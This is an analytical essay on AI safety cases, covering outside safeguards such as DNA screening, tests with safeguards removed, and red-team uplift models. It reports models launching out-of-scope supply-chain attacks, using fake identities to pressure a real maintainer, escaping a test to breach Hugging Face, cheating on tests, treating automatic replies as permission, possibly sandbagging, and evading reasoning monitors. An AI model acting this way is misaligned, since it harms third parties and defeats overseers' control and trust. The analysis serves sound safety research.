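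But a rule that is not expected to bind can still be valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1 in 4 chance that gas becomes expensive, coal returns, and the lack of the rule then causes 1,000 deaths a year. The expected number of deaths from repeal is 0.25 × 1,000 = 250 a year, although the most likely number is zero. Considering only the most likely future would leave out these expected deaths.

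The White House's 2003 general guidance on regulatory analysis advises agencies to consider several baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice makes a large difference. For a repeal, the minimum seems to be one comparison with the rule in force and another with it gone, along with a reason to believe that the market will achieve what the rule does.

### Leaving the harm to another regulator

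An assessor can also overlook the same harm by trusting a law too much. Langberg (2014), in *A “Full and Fair” Discussion of Environmental Impacts in NEPA EISs*, read forty of the environmental impact statements that agencies write under NEPA to see how they handled pollution that some other law would regulate. More often than not, the agencies asserted that the project would comply with that law and did not explain how much pollution would remain.

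In her leading example, two agencies assessed a surface coal mine and an adjoining highway in West Virginia. For dust and noise, they listed the laws that would apply, and the Army Corps of Engineers deferred to the officials who enforced them. Residents could not learn from this how dusty the mine would be.

A promise to comply with a permit gives at best an upper limit. The paper mill may lawfully emit 100 tonnes, so if the owner says only that the new production line will keep the mill within its permit, the public does not learn that emissions will rise from 60 tonnes to 90. Some kinds of harm may also not be covered by any permit. Langberg describes a proposed oil refinery at Hampton Roads, Virginia, that needed at least six permits. A study of that dispute found that no two agencies had considered the same factors. Each could have assumed in good faith that someone else was considering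 the rest.

The survey has clear limits. Langberg searched EPA's database for the words "permit" and "other environmental laws" and chose projects that were likely to need permits, so little can be inferred from her sample about impact statements in general, as she makes clear. She judged the statements qualitatively, and "more often than not" is a loose measure. Her finding does have some independent support, because EPA's staff had commented on the same statements and in most instances also complained that the discussion was missing.

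Langberg wants agencies to assess how other laws will shape a project's effects, at least where those laws will largely determine how the project is built. Her legal argument rested heavily on the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations, which the Council has since removed. Even before the removal, a federal court in Oregon had declined to require a thorough discussion of every applicable law. The practical argument does not depend on the regulations. Assessors can count another agency's protection, provided they say what it will achieve and what effects will remain.

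### Protection outside an AI developer's control

A developer writing a safety case for an AI model faces both temptations. Suppose it finds that the model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. The developer might argue that the novice would still have to buy DNA and that the supplier would refuse the order, or that the police would intervene. It might add that its competitors have promised to take similar precautions. The developer controls none of these safeguards, and some could disappear much more easily than others.

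Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checking who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done so voluntarily since 2009, when several of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In April 2024 the White House published a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but no replacement had appeared by the end of 2025. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes binding.

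The American requirement was therefore in doubt about a year after its publication. Suppliers had been screening before the requirement existed, so screening did not end. An assessor who assumed that without the requirement there would be no screening at all would repeat the mistake EPA made with its baseline frozen at 1970.

Partial screening is less effective than partial pollution control, though. Pollution falls by roughly half if half of all mills run their scrubbers, but an attacker facing a market where 80% of DNA suppliers screen can look for one of the other 20%. The share of suppliers that screen is therefore a poor estimate of the share of attackers they stop.

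AI can also weaken screening. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign toxins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar while their structure stayed similar. Many of the new sequences got past screening software. After its makers updated it, the software caught on average 97% of the variants judged most likely to work. Developers who count screening as an independent barrier in a safety case should check whether the model under assessment could help a user get around it.

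**Law enforcement** is the least likely of the three to disappear. Making a biological weapon is a federal crime in the United States, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment, and no government is about to legalise it. The difficulty is finding out about an attempt in time. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post, and the authorities found out because the supplier became suspicious. A DNA supplier could alert them in the same way, so if suppliers stopped screening orders, the police would also lose some of their warnings.

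**Voluntary commitments.** In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release, among other things. Sixteen companies made a broader set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set includes a penalty for companies that break their promises, and some developers' own policies let them lower their safeguards if rivals do.

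Since January 2026, California has made some of these promises firmer by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a developer that relies on a rival's framework is relying on commitments the rival can lawfully change. The law itself might not last, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

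### How long a developer may count on others

One argument for assuming that all of this protection is absent is that it can disappear quickly. A president can withdraw a requirement in a day, but a developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies. One argument for counting the protection is that it is reducing risk now. If the assessor ignores it, the developer may refuse legitimate questions from thousands of biologists to prevent attacks that suppliers and the police would have stopped anyway.

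EPA's point about salt also applies here. An assessor who ignores DNA screening cannot tell apart an attack that requires a purchase from a supplier that screens orders and one that requires only household goods. The developer could then spend its effort on the wrong attack.

Suppose that a model would lead to 0.02 successful attacks a year if neither suppliers nor police did anything. Supplier screening stops 80% of them, and the police stop half of the rest. Without tips from suppliers, the police stop only a quarter. The developer will tolerate at most 0.005 attacks a year.

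| Outside protection | Successful attacks a year | Tolerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening and police | 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002 | Yes |
| Screening only | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 | Yes |
| Police only, without tips | 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015 | No |
| Neither | 0.02 | No |

The safety case depends on screening. If screening ends, the risk rises by 0.015 − 0.002 = 0.013 attacks a year for as long as the model stays in use without further safeguards:

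added attacks = added risk per year × years until the developer withdraws or restricts the model

If the developer runs the model on its own computers, notices that screening has ended and blocks the dangerous topics within three months, the loss of screening adds about 0.003 attacks (0.013 × 0.25). If the developer has published the weights and people keep using them for five years, the loss adds 0.065 attacks (0.013 × 5), twenty times as many. The developer's ability to react matters more here than the exact chance that screening will end.

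That suggests a time limit like the 100 years for nuclear waste, but much shorter and tied to the developer's own response. A developer that hosts its model could reasonably count DNA screening as a safeguard only while it monitors screening for changes and has a tested plan to add restrictions if screening weakens. If someone stole the weights, the developer could no longer restrict the stolen copy.

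I would not let a decision to publish weights depend on protection that others can withdraw during the model's useful life. This is stricter than weighting the loss of protection by its probability. With screening throughout, the expected number of attacks over five years is 5 × 0.002 = 0.01. If there were a 1 in 5 chance that screening ended on the day of release, that would add 0.2 × 0.065 = 0.013. The total of 0.023 is just below the 0.025 that the developer would tolerate. But a slightly higher chance of losing screening would push it over, and nobody has a record of such losses comparable to the drilling record in New Mexico.

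A safety case can rely on criminal law for longer because it is unlikely to disappear, but the developer should use the rate at which police succeed without tips from suppliers.

Developers may object that they will have no reason to support screening if it earns them no credit. EPA required monitoring and active controls at repositories anyway, and a company or regulator could do the same here. Credit also shouldn't become automatic, because DNA suppliers may relax if AI models refuse to help novices, while AI developers relax because suppliers screen orders. Each would then be relying on work the other had stopped doing, as happened at Hampton Roads.

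## Testing AI models with their safeguards removed

An AI developer can measure what a model does without its safeguards by taking off the filters, giving the model a few hundred dangerous tasks and recording its behavior. Engineers never run the factory press without its cage, the Yucca Mountain analysts could remove barriers only in a computer model, and an assessor has to estimate what would happen without DNA screening because nobody will abolish screening to find out. The AI tests still measure an altered model in an artificial setting, and the meaning of the results depends partly on how the testers removed the safeguards.

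### Three ways to remove a safeguard

A helpful-only model is trained not to refuse, so testing it shows what a user could get from the released model if every jailbreak worked. Real jailbreaks take time to find and may work on only some questions, and the developer may notice and close the account. These tests therefore tend to overestimate what a customer could get by jailbreaking the model. They better approximate what a thief could get by copying the weights and training the refusals away. They may even underestimate that danger, because the thief can also train the model in whatever subject the attack requires.

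Testers can also take the ordinary model and switch off the classifiers around it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, does this in its hacking tests, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026. The model keeps its refusal training, so it may still refuse some requests. This setup represents an attacker who has found a way past the classifiers, or a setting where none are running. Testers may also be using an early version of the model. When AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

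If a developer publishes a model's weights, testers can alter their own copy as an attacker would. The assumption that safeguards are removed is hardly counterfactual here, since people already share versions of many open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests. The testers' copy differs from a real attacker's mainly in the skill and money used to make it. A large laboratory can probably get more capability out of the model this year than almost any criminal could, but the weights stay in circulation for years while methods improve.

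### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. Before the release, they tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could.

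The team imagined an attacker with technical skill, good equipment and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. Extra training brought the model's refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. The team then trained it for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and separately for hacking.

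For biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

One set of questions covers the stages of building a biological weapon, from idea to release. The public version of gpt-oss scored zero on these questions because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and scored lower than o3 on the rest. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

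Removing gpt-oss's refusals did not improve its hacking results, because the original model had never refused in those tests. Training the altered model on 264 challenges raised its score on professional-level problems slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, got through any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. The altered gpt-oss mostly failed because of general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

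These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates gpt-oss's relative danger, because Wallace and colleagues gave only their own model the extra training. But its absolute score could be too low, because they used a fairly small training set and basic tools, and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text.

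OpenAI cut some of the biology training data for gpt-oss by about half, but did not do so for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. In one experiment, both models received the same training to remove refusals and then performed about equally well in biology. An attacker may therefore gain little by restoring the missing data, but by the same reasoning, removing it deserves little credit as a safeguard.

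The study's findings on hacking are now out of date. AISI reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model it had tested for hacking, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. In October, AISI published an assessment of open-weight models for designing proteins. Filtering their training data worked as a safeguard, but further training might undo its effect.

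### The safety gap and model size

The gpt-oss team could use an internal laboratory's methods, but in July 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI published free software that lets anyone run a simpler version of the same check. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the safety gap as the difference in a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" with and without its safeguards. They found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models this way.

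The software removes refusals by further training or by changing the weights directly, and tests the model before and after. Dombrowski and colleagues also included the accidental weakening of refusals, which may happen when a company retrains a model on harmless examples for its own business.

A direct test would put realistic questions about weapons to the model and compare its replies with expert answers. As far as the team knew, no such test existed, and publishing one could be dangerous. They multiplied two easier measurements instead:

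effective dangerous capability = accuracy on related multiple-choice questions × share of harmful requests the model complies with

The multiple-choice questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. If a model does refuse, the software reads off which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. Refusals therefore affect only the second factor.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The gap widened as the models got larger. Invented figures show why. Suppose two models comply with 10% of harmful requests before the change and 90% after it:

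| Model | Accuracy | Safeguards intact | Safeguards removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Large | 80% | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Refusals hide a lot of knowledge in the large model and very little in the small one. Testing the two models with their safeguards in place would have shown a difference of only 0.05.

The gap widens with model size partly because larger models know more, and the formula makes the gap proportional to accuracy when compliance changes by the same amount. The formula also counts correct guesses. A model that knew nothing would pick the right answer out of four 25% of the time and still show a gap of 0.20, so most of the small model's 0.24 comes from guessing. Correcting for this would increase the contrast between small and large models. The absolute numbers are less trustworthy, because choosing the right option from a list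 is much easier than giving someone instructions that work.

### AISI's tests with classifiers off

AISI's recent tests examine what a model can do when told to attack and what it does without that instruction. The second kind tests behaviour more than ability, and it produced the most widely reported numbers of 2026.

AISI tested the security skills of OpenAI's models in a simulated environment, with the classifiers off, and counted how often they attacked software outside the test's scope. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker slips malicious code into a component that other people's software relies on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented people to deceive developers and used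 fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It still completed a few attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

The 29.2% rate was measured without OpenAI's standard safeguards, which are designed to block this behaviour, so it would be a poor forecast for ordinary customers. AISI also drew on earlier incidents to design its scenario, making it more likely to provoke an attack than most office work.

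The replies Astra received may also have raised the figure. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person would presumably have said no. But companies use agents largely to avoid having a person on hand to answer, so the lack of a supervisor doesn't make the test unrealistic.

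The rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra is harder to interpret. Completing an attack requires both the willingness to start and the skill to finish, so a less skilled model may score zero because it tries and fails. OpenAI writes in its safety documentation that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be true if Astra breaks the rules less often in general but is more likely to carry out an elaborate attack in this setting. A safety case that quoted only one finding would mislead its reader.

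AISI's newest test, Zero Energy, measures a model's ability to attack a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The model starts without login details and has to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

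### Which way the errors run

**Damage from the removal** makes the estimate too low. Training a model to stop refusing can also make it worse at other tasks, and a tester might mistake a damaged model for a harmless one. Testers usually check for this by comparing the model's performance on harmless tasks before and after the training. Suppose it answers 80% of ordinary chemistry questions correctly with its refusals in place and 72% without them. If the altered model scores 45% on the dangerous questions and the damage lowered both scores by the same proportion, an undamaged model would score about 45 × 80/72 = 50%.

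Wallace and colleagues ran a check of this kind and found little loss. Dombrowski and colleagues found that changing the weights directly preserved the quality of ordinary answers better than further training did, so an assessor who tries only one method may accidentally pick the one that lowers that quality more.

Removing safeguards can also make a model more capable if testers train it in the dangerous subject at the same time. The estimate is then too high for a novice who couldn't do that training. Wallace and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound because assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

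**Weak elicitation**, meaning a failure to get the model's best performance, also makes the estimate too low. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it allowed 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. The model was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The model failed on one network that imitates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems on the way to the equipment, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

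Extra attempts help some attackers more than others. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional hacking problem to solve 75% of them. Someone at home searching published code for weaknesses can make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed in a company's live network probably cannot.

The test environment can push the estimate in the other direction. Zero Energy has errors of both kinds, most of which AISI acknowledges, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026):

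| Condition in Zero Energy | Likely effect on the estimate of what a real attacker could do |
|---|---|
| No security staff responding to the attack | Too high |
| A Windows protection for stored passwords switched off | Too high |
| A network error that let the models reach internal systems directly | Too high |
| Internet access off | Too low |
| No human expert steering the model | Too low |
| Limited budget and fairly simple tools | Too low |

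Nobody can add these up because AISI has not measured how large each one is. AISI describes the results as the models' minimum capabilities. That is reasonable for this network, but the models might do worse against a company with a competent security team.

Cheating is another source of error. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, by taking an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of cases. A model that finds the answer key will get a score that is too high, since a real company's systems don't contain one. If the model breaks a rule of the exercise to get into a computer, it is less clear whether its score is too high or too low, because real attackers ignore rules too.

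A model that recognises it is being tested can appear more or less dangerous than it is. In a test of its abilities, it might deliberately underperform, which would make the estimate too low. In a test of its behaviour, it might act well because it expects someone to be watching, or attack because it thinks the victims are imaginary.

AISI had reason to examine the last possibility after Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked real people during a test in July. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. Correcting this belief might not have stopped the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Repeatedly telling it that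 the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

The replays were simulations, so a model that doubted those warnings was right, but that doubt doesn't explain why it agreed that the harm would be real and then went ahead. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their results support this, at least for Mythos 5.

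Good behaviour is harder to interpret. When Anthropic replayed the original run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of cases and three other models did so in 0 to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test. If it is due to awareness, the low rates underestimate how often the models would attack when they didn't think they were being tested.

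Testers look for signs of awareness in the reasoning a model writes as it works. That evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade systems that monitor this reasoning, though so far mostly when testers told them to.

### When the assumption comes true

Testing a model with its classifiers off makes the counterfactual assumption true for as long as the test runs. If the model can reach the outside world during that time, people there face the unmitigated risk. By contrast, setting the leak path factor to 1 in a nuclear safety analysis changes only a calculation and releases no plutonium.

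In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal hacking tests. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, their guardrails hindered the work, and it had to use GLM-5.2 instead.

AISI's incident came later the same month, while it was running a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. No model had to escape, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. On 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

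In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm, but writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The test therefore relied for protection on the alertness of people who did not know they had this role.

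The 10 runs are also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An assessor who treated 9 out of 43 as a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves would count parts of the same episode more than once.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome unsurprising but thought it stranger that AISI had run such agents without restricting their network. An OpenAI spokesperson stressed that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Both points are fair, but neither fully explains why a model would deceive a stranger to win an exercise. AISI lists several contributing causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt made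 the task look impossible within its limits, and nobody had told the agents to avoid the open internet or social engineering. Yet some agents went beyond the task's limits even when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended.

AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The judgement should have had a time limit, as should any assumption that guards will protect a waste site.

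Anthropic's own incidents had a different cause, a configuration error. Four times, in tests built by the same outside partner, Claude models running without their usual safeguards reached real systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched its records, with Claude reviewing 9.2 million transcripts, and found no other cases of similar severity.

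### What OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI changed

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) committed the company to stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It restarted the run ten days later. By September, OpenAI was writing that a model with Astra's hacking ability needs safeguards against both malicious users and its own unauthorised actions, during development as well as before release. Under that policy, removing the customer-facing filters for a test no longer leaves the model without safeguards.

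At the end of August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to its incident report, AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

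This principle is sound, but a real attacker has internet access, so a test without it may understate what the model could do. Evaluators can restore some realism by simulating the internet, as AISI did for the supply-chain tests, but the model may then recognise the simulation.

AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. As in Anthropic's tests, a configuration error gave the models more access than intended. Anthropic's error had exposed real organisations, while AISI's gave the models access to the inside of the simulated network and made the result harder to interpret. AISI plans to correct the error in the next version.

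## Using results without safeguards in AI safety cases

If tests show that a model could not cause a particular harm with its safeguards removed, the developer can argue that the released model is safe even if every safeguard fails. If the model could cause the harm, the results show how much the safeguards have to achieve, and the developer needs separate evidence that they achieve it.

### Arguing that the model could not cause the harm

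Buhl and colleagues use the first kind of case, an inability argument, in their sketch of an AI safety case. They claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, divide that claim into "red lines" (abilities the model must not have), and cite evidence that the model crosses none of them. They do not claim that such a case would be sound for a real system. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the same form of argument to hacking.

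Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first in a series covering all its models, uses an inability argument for the weaker ones. Anthropic keeps models such as Claude Sonnet 4 under baseline protections, called ASL-2, and puts more capable models under ASL-3, which adds classifiers that block dangerous biology content. The report argues that the ASL-2 models add little catastrophic risk even if someone has full access to them.

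The evidence includes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had a version of Sonnet 4 without safeguards scored 42%, or 1.7 times as much. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protection was 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70%.

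Opus 4 scored below the 70% threshold, but Anthropic gave a margin of 13 points either way, so the true score could have been as high as 76%. The margin for Sonnet 4 was 11 points, which puts its upper end at 53%. Based on this and other tests, Anthropic decided that it could rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. It is right to require the top of the range to be below the threshold, because an inability argument fails if the model might have the ability.

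The argument needs several premises, and a critic can attack each of them:

| Premise | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Causing the harm with the model's help requires a particular ability | A route to the harm that does not need that ability |
| A model that fails the test would also fail at the real task | A test that is harder than the real task in some irrelevant way |
| Testers saw the model's best performance | Weak tools, damage from removing the refusals, or deliberate underperformance |
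| The score is clearly below the threshold | A margin of error that includes the threshold, or a threshold set too high |
| Attackers will not make the model more capable | Further training, better tools, or attackers with more skill than expected |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contains a checklist of such defeaters for an inability argument about hacking. One is circularity, where a test's designers assume that AI systems lack an ability and the developer then cites the test as proof that its model lacks it. For example, testers might leave out the hardest laboratory step because they think no model could help with it. Another is a conflict between two safety cases. A developer might argue in one that its model is harmless because no criminal could afford to train it further, and defend light security in the other on the grounds that only well-funded states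 would try to steal it. These arguments conflict because the first leaves out states, which could afford the training.

A developer can also preserve an inability argument by changing the threshold. In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons was a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it. By August, Anthropic had changed the threshold to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic now says its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the danger better, since almost any useful tool helps an expert somewhat. But a reader who sees "below the threshold" in both reports could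 easily conclude that nothing had changed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) accepts that developers sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending.

The main advantage of an inability argument is that it doesn't depend on safeguards working. If a model could not help with a weapon even without its classifiers, the safety case still holds when someone accidentally switches them off. This argument is becoming unavailable to developers of the most capable models, at least for biology and hacking.

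### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers a case where the inability argument fails because a hypothetical developer's model could, without safeguards, help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the released model adds less than a tolerable amount of risk.

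The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans and a bounty for reported jailbreaks. The developer also retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours to block jailbreaks it has found.

The developer measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that cover the route to harm, and a paid red team tries to get the model to answer them. For each red team member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from the model without safeguards), so even a test of the protected model requires results from the model without safeguards.

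Real bans would keep interrupting the red team, so the developer instead tells members when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have lost. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. In an invented example, a novice using the model without safeguards would get 90 useful answers in 30 days. The red team spends 50 days finding ways to get the same 90 answers from the safeguarded model, and would have lost two accounts to bans. If a new account takes five days, the safeguards add 50 + 2 × 5 = 60 days.

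**Turning effort into risk.** Clymer and colleagues' "uplift model" assumes that safeguards only slow novices down. Someone who makes r requests at a rate of Q a day needs r/Q days with the stripped model, plus a time E(r) to evade the safeguards of the protected one. The chance of success is the same at the end of either period:

chance with safeguards after (r/Q + E(r)) days = chance without safeguards after r/Q days

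In the example, a novice has the same chance after 90 days with the protected model as after 30 days with the stripped one. The developer combines these chances with an estimate of how long novices persist before they give up:

risk = attempts a year × damage per success × average chance of success

uplift = risk with the protected model − risk with no model

(In the paper, the formula for the risk with no model contains the success curve for the stripped model. This is apparently a misprint, because the definitions include a separate curve for a world without the model.)

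The paper gives the formulas but shows its risk values only as curves, so the figures below are invented. Suppose there are five attempts a year, and each would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded. Without safeguards, the chance of success is zero for the first half-month of a project and then rises by 2 percentage points a month. The safeguards triple the time needed, regardless of the project's length.

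| When the novice gives up | Share of attempts | Chance with no model | Chance with the stripped model | Chance with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| After 3 months | 30% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| After 6 months | 10% | 1% | 11% | 3% |
| Average | | 0.16% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year | | 8 | 160 | 30 |

Without safeguards, the model would add 160 − 8 = 152 expected deaths a year. If the developer tolerates 25, the safeguards have to cut the added risk by a factor of about six. With the safeguards, the model adds 30 − 8 = 22, which is below the limit, so the developer may release it.

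The developer infers the 30 expected deaths with the protected model from an earlier point on the stripped model's success curve. If testers failed to draw out the stripped model's full ability, and the true chance of success rises by 4 points a month, that figure doubles to 60 and the added risk becomes 52, even though the safeguards and the red team's results are unchanged. Errors in the red team's results can also change the estimate substantially. If a real novice needed only twice as long as with the stripped model, rather than three times as long, the protected model would add 47 deaths a year.

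### The assumptions in the uplift model

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions, admit that some are false, and argue that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. Some of their choices are clearly cautious. The red team may answer the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas a real novice needs the answers in the order the project requires. Red-team members also know more about jailbreaking than most novices.

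The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is harder to make cautious. Publicity about a capable model might encourage more people to try, so the worlds with and without the model need separate estimates of attempts. If attempts rose from five a year to eight, the protected model would lead to 8 × 6 = 48 expected deaths, compared with 8 from the five attempts in a world without the model, so it would add 40. If a developer tried to be careful by assuming eight attempts in both worlds, the estimated increase would be only about 35, because the baseline would rise too.

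The model also treats attempts as independent, but one published jailbreak can help every novice at once, just as one cipher could defeat both filters in the earlier example. Clymer and colleagues simulate this possibility separately.

They call their approach a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is still generally better than no model. That seems right for finding out which inputs matter, but the model is less convincing as proof that risk is below 25 when a modest change in one input gives 47. They also think the approach suits harms that take weeks of repeated help, such as making a pathogen, and fits badly where a few answers are enough.

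### When a jailbreak defeats every safeguard

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer continues red-teaming after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing that risk is on course to exceed the limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, the developer simulates the worst case, in which somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on every request and the model behaves from then on like the version without safeguards.

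The risk takes time to reach its new level, because a novice who is partway through a project keeps their progress and continues at the faster rate. In the paper's illustrative run, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a response that takes one month is in time.

The margin depends on the developer noticing that a safeguard has failed. If the response takes one month, the developer has two months to discover the failure. If it goes unnoticed for longer, the risk will exceed the limit.

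The safety case also includes the claim that safeguards will stay in place as long as the model is in use. Clymer and colleagues support this by citing the developer's own policies and observing that nobody outside the company seems likely to be able and willing to remove the safeguards. Neither point covers the developer removing them by accident.

### Framework rules on results with and without safeguards

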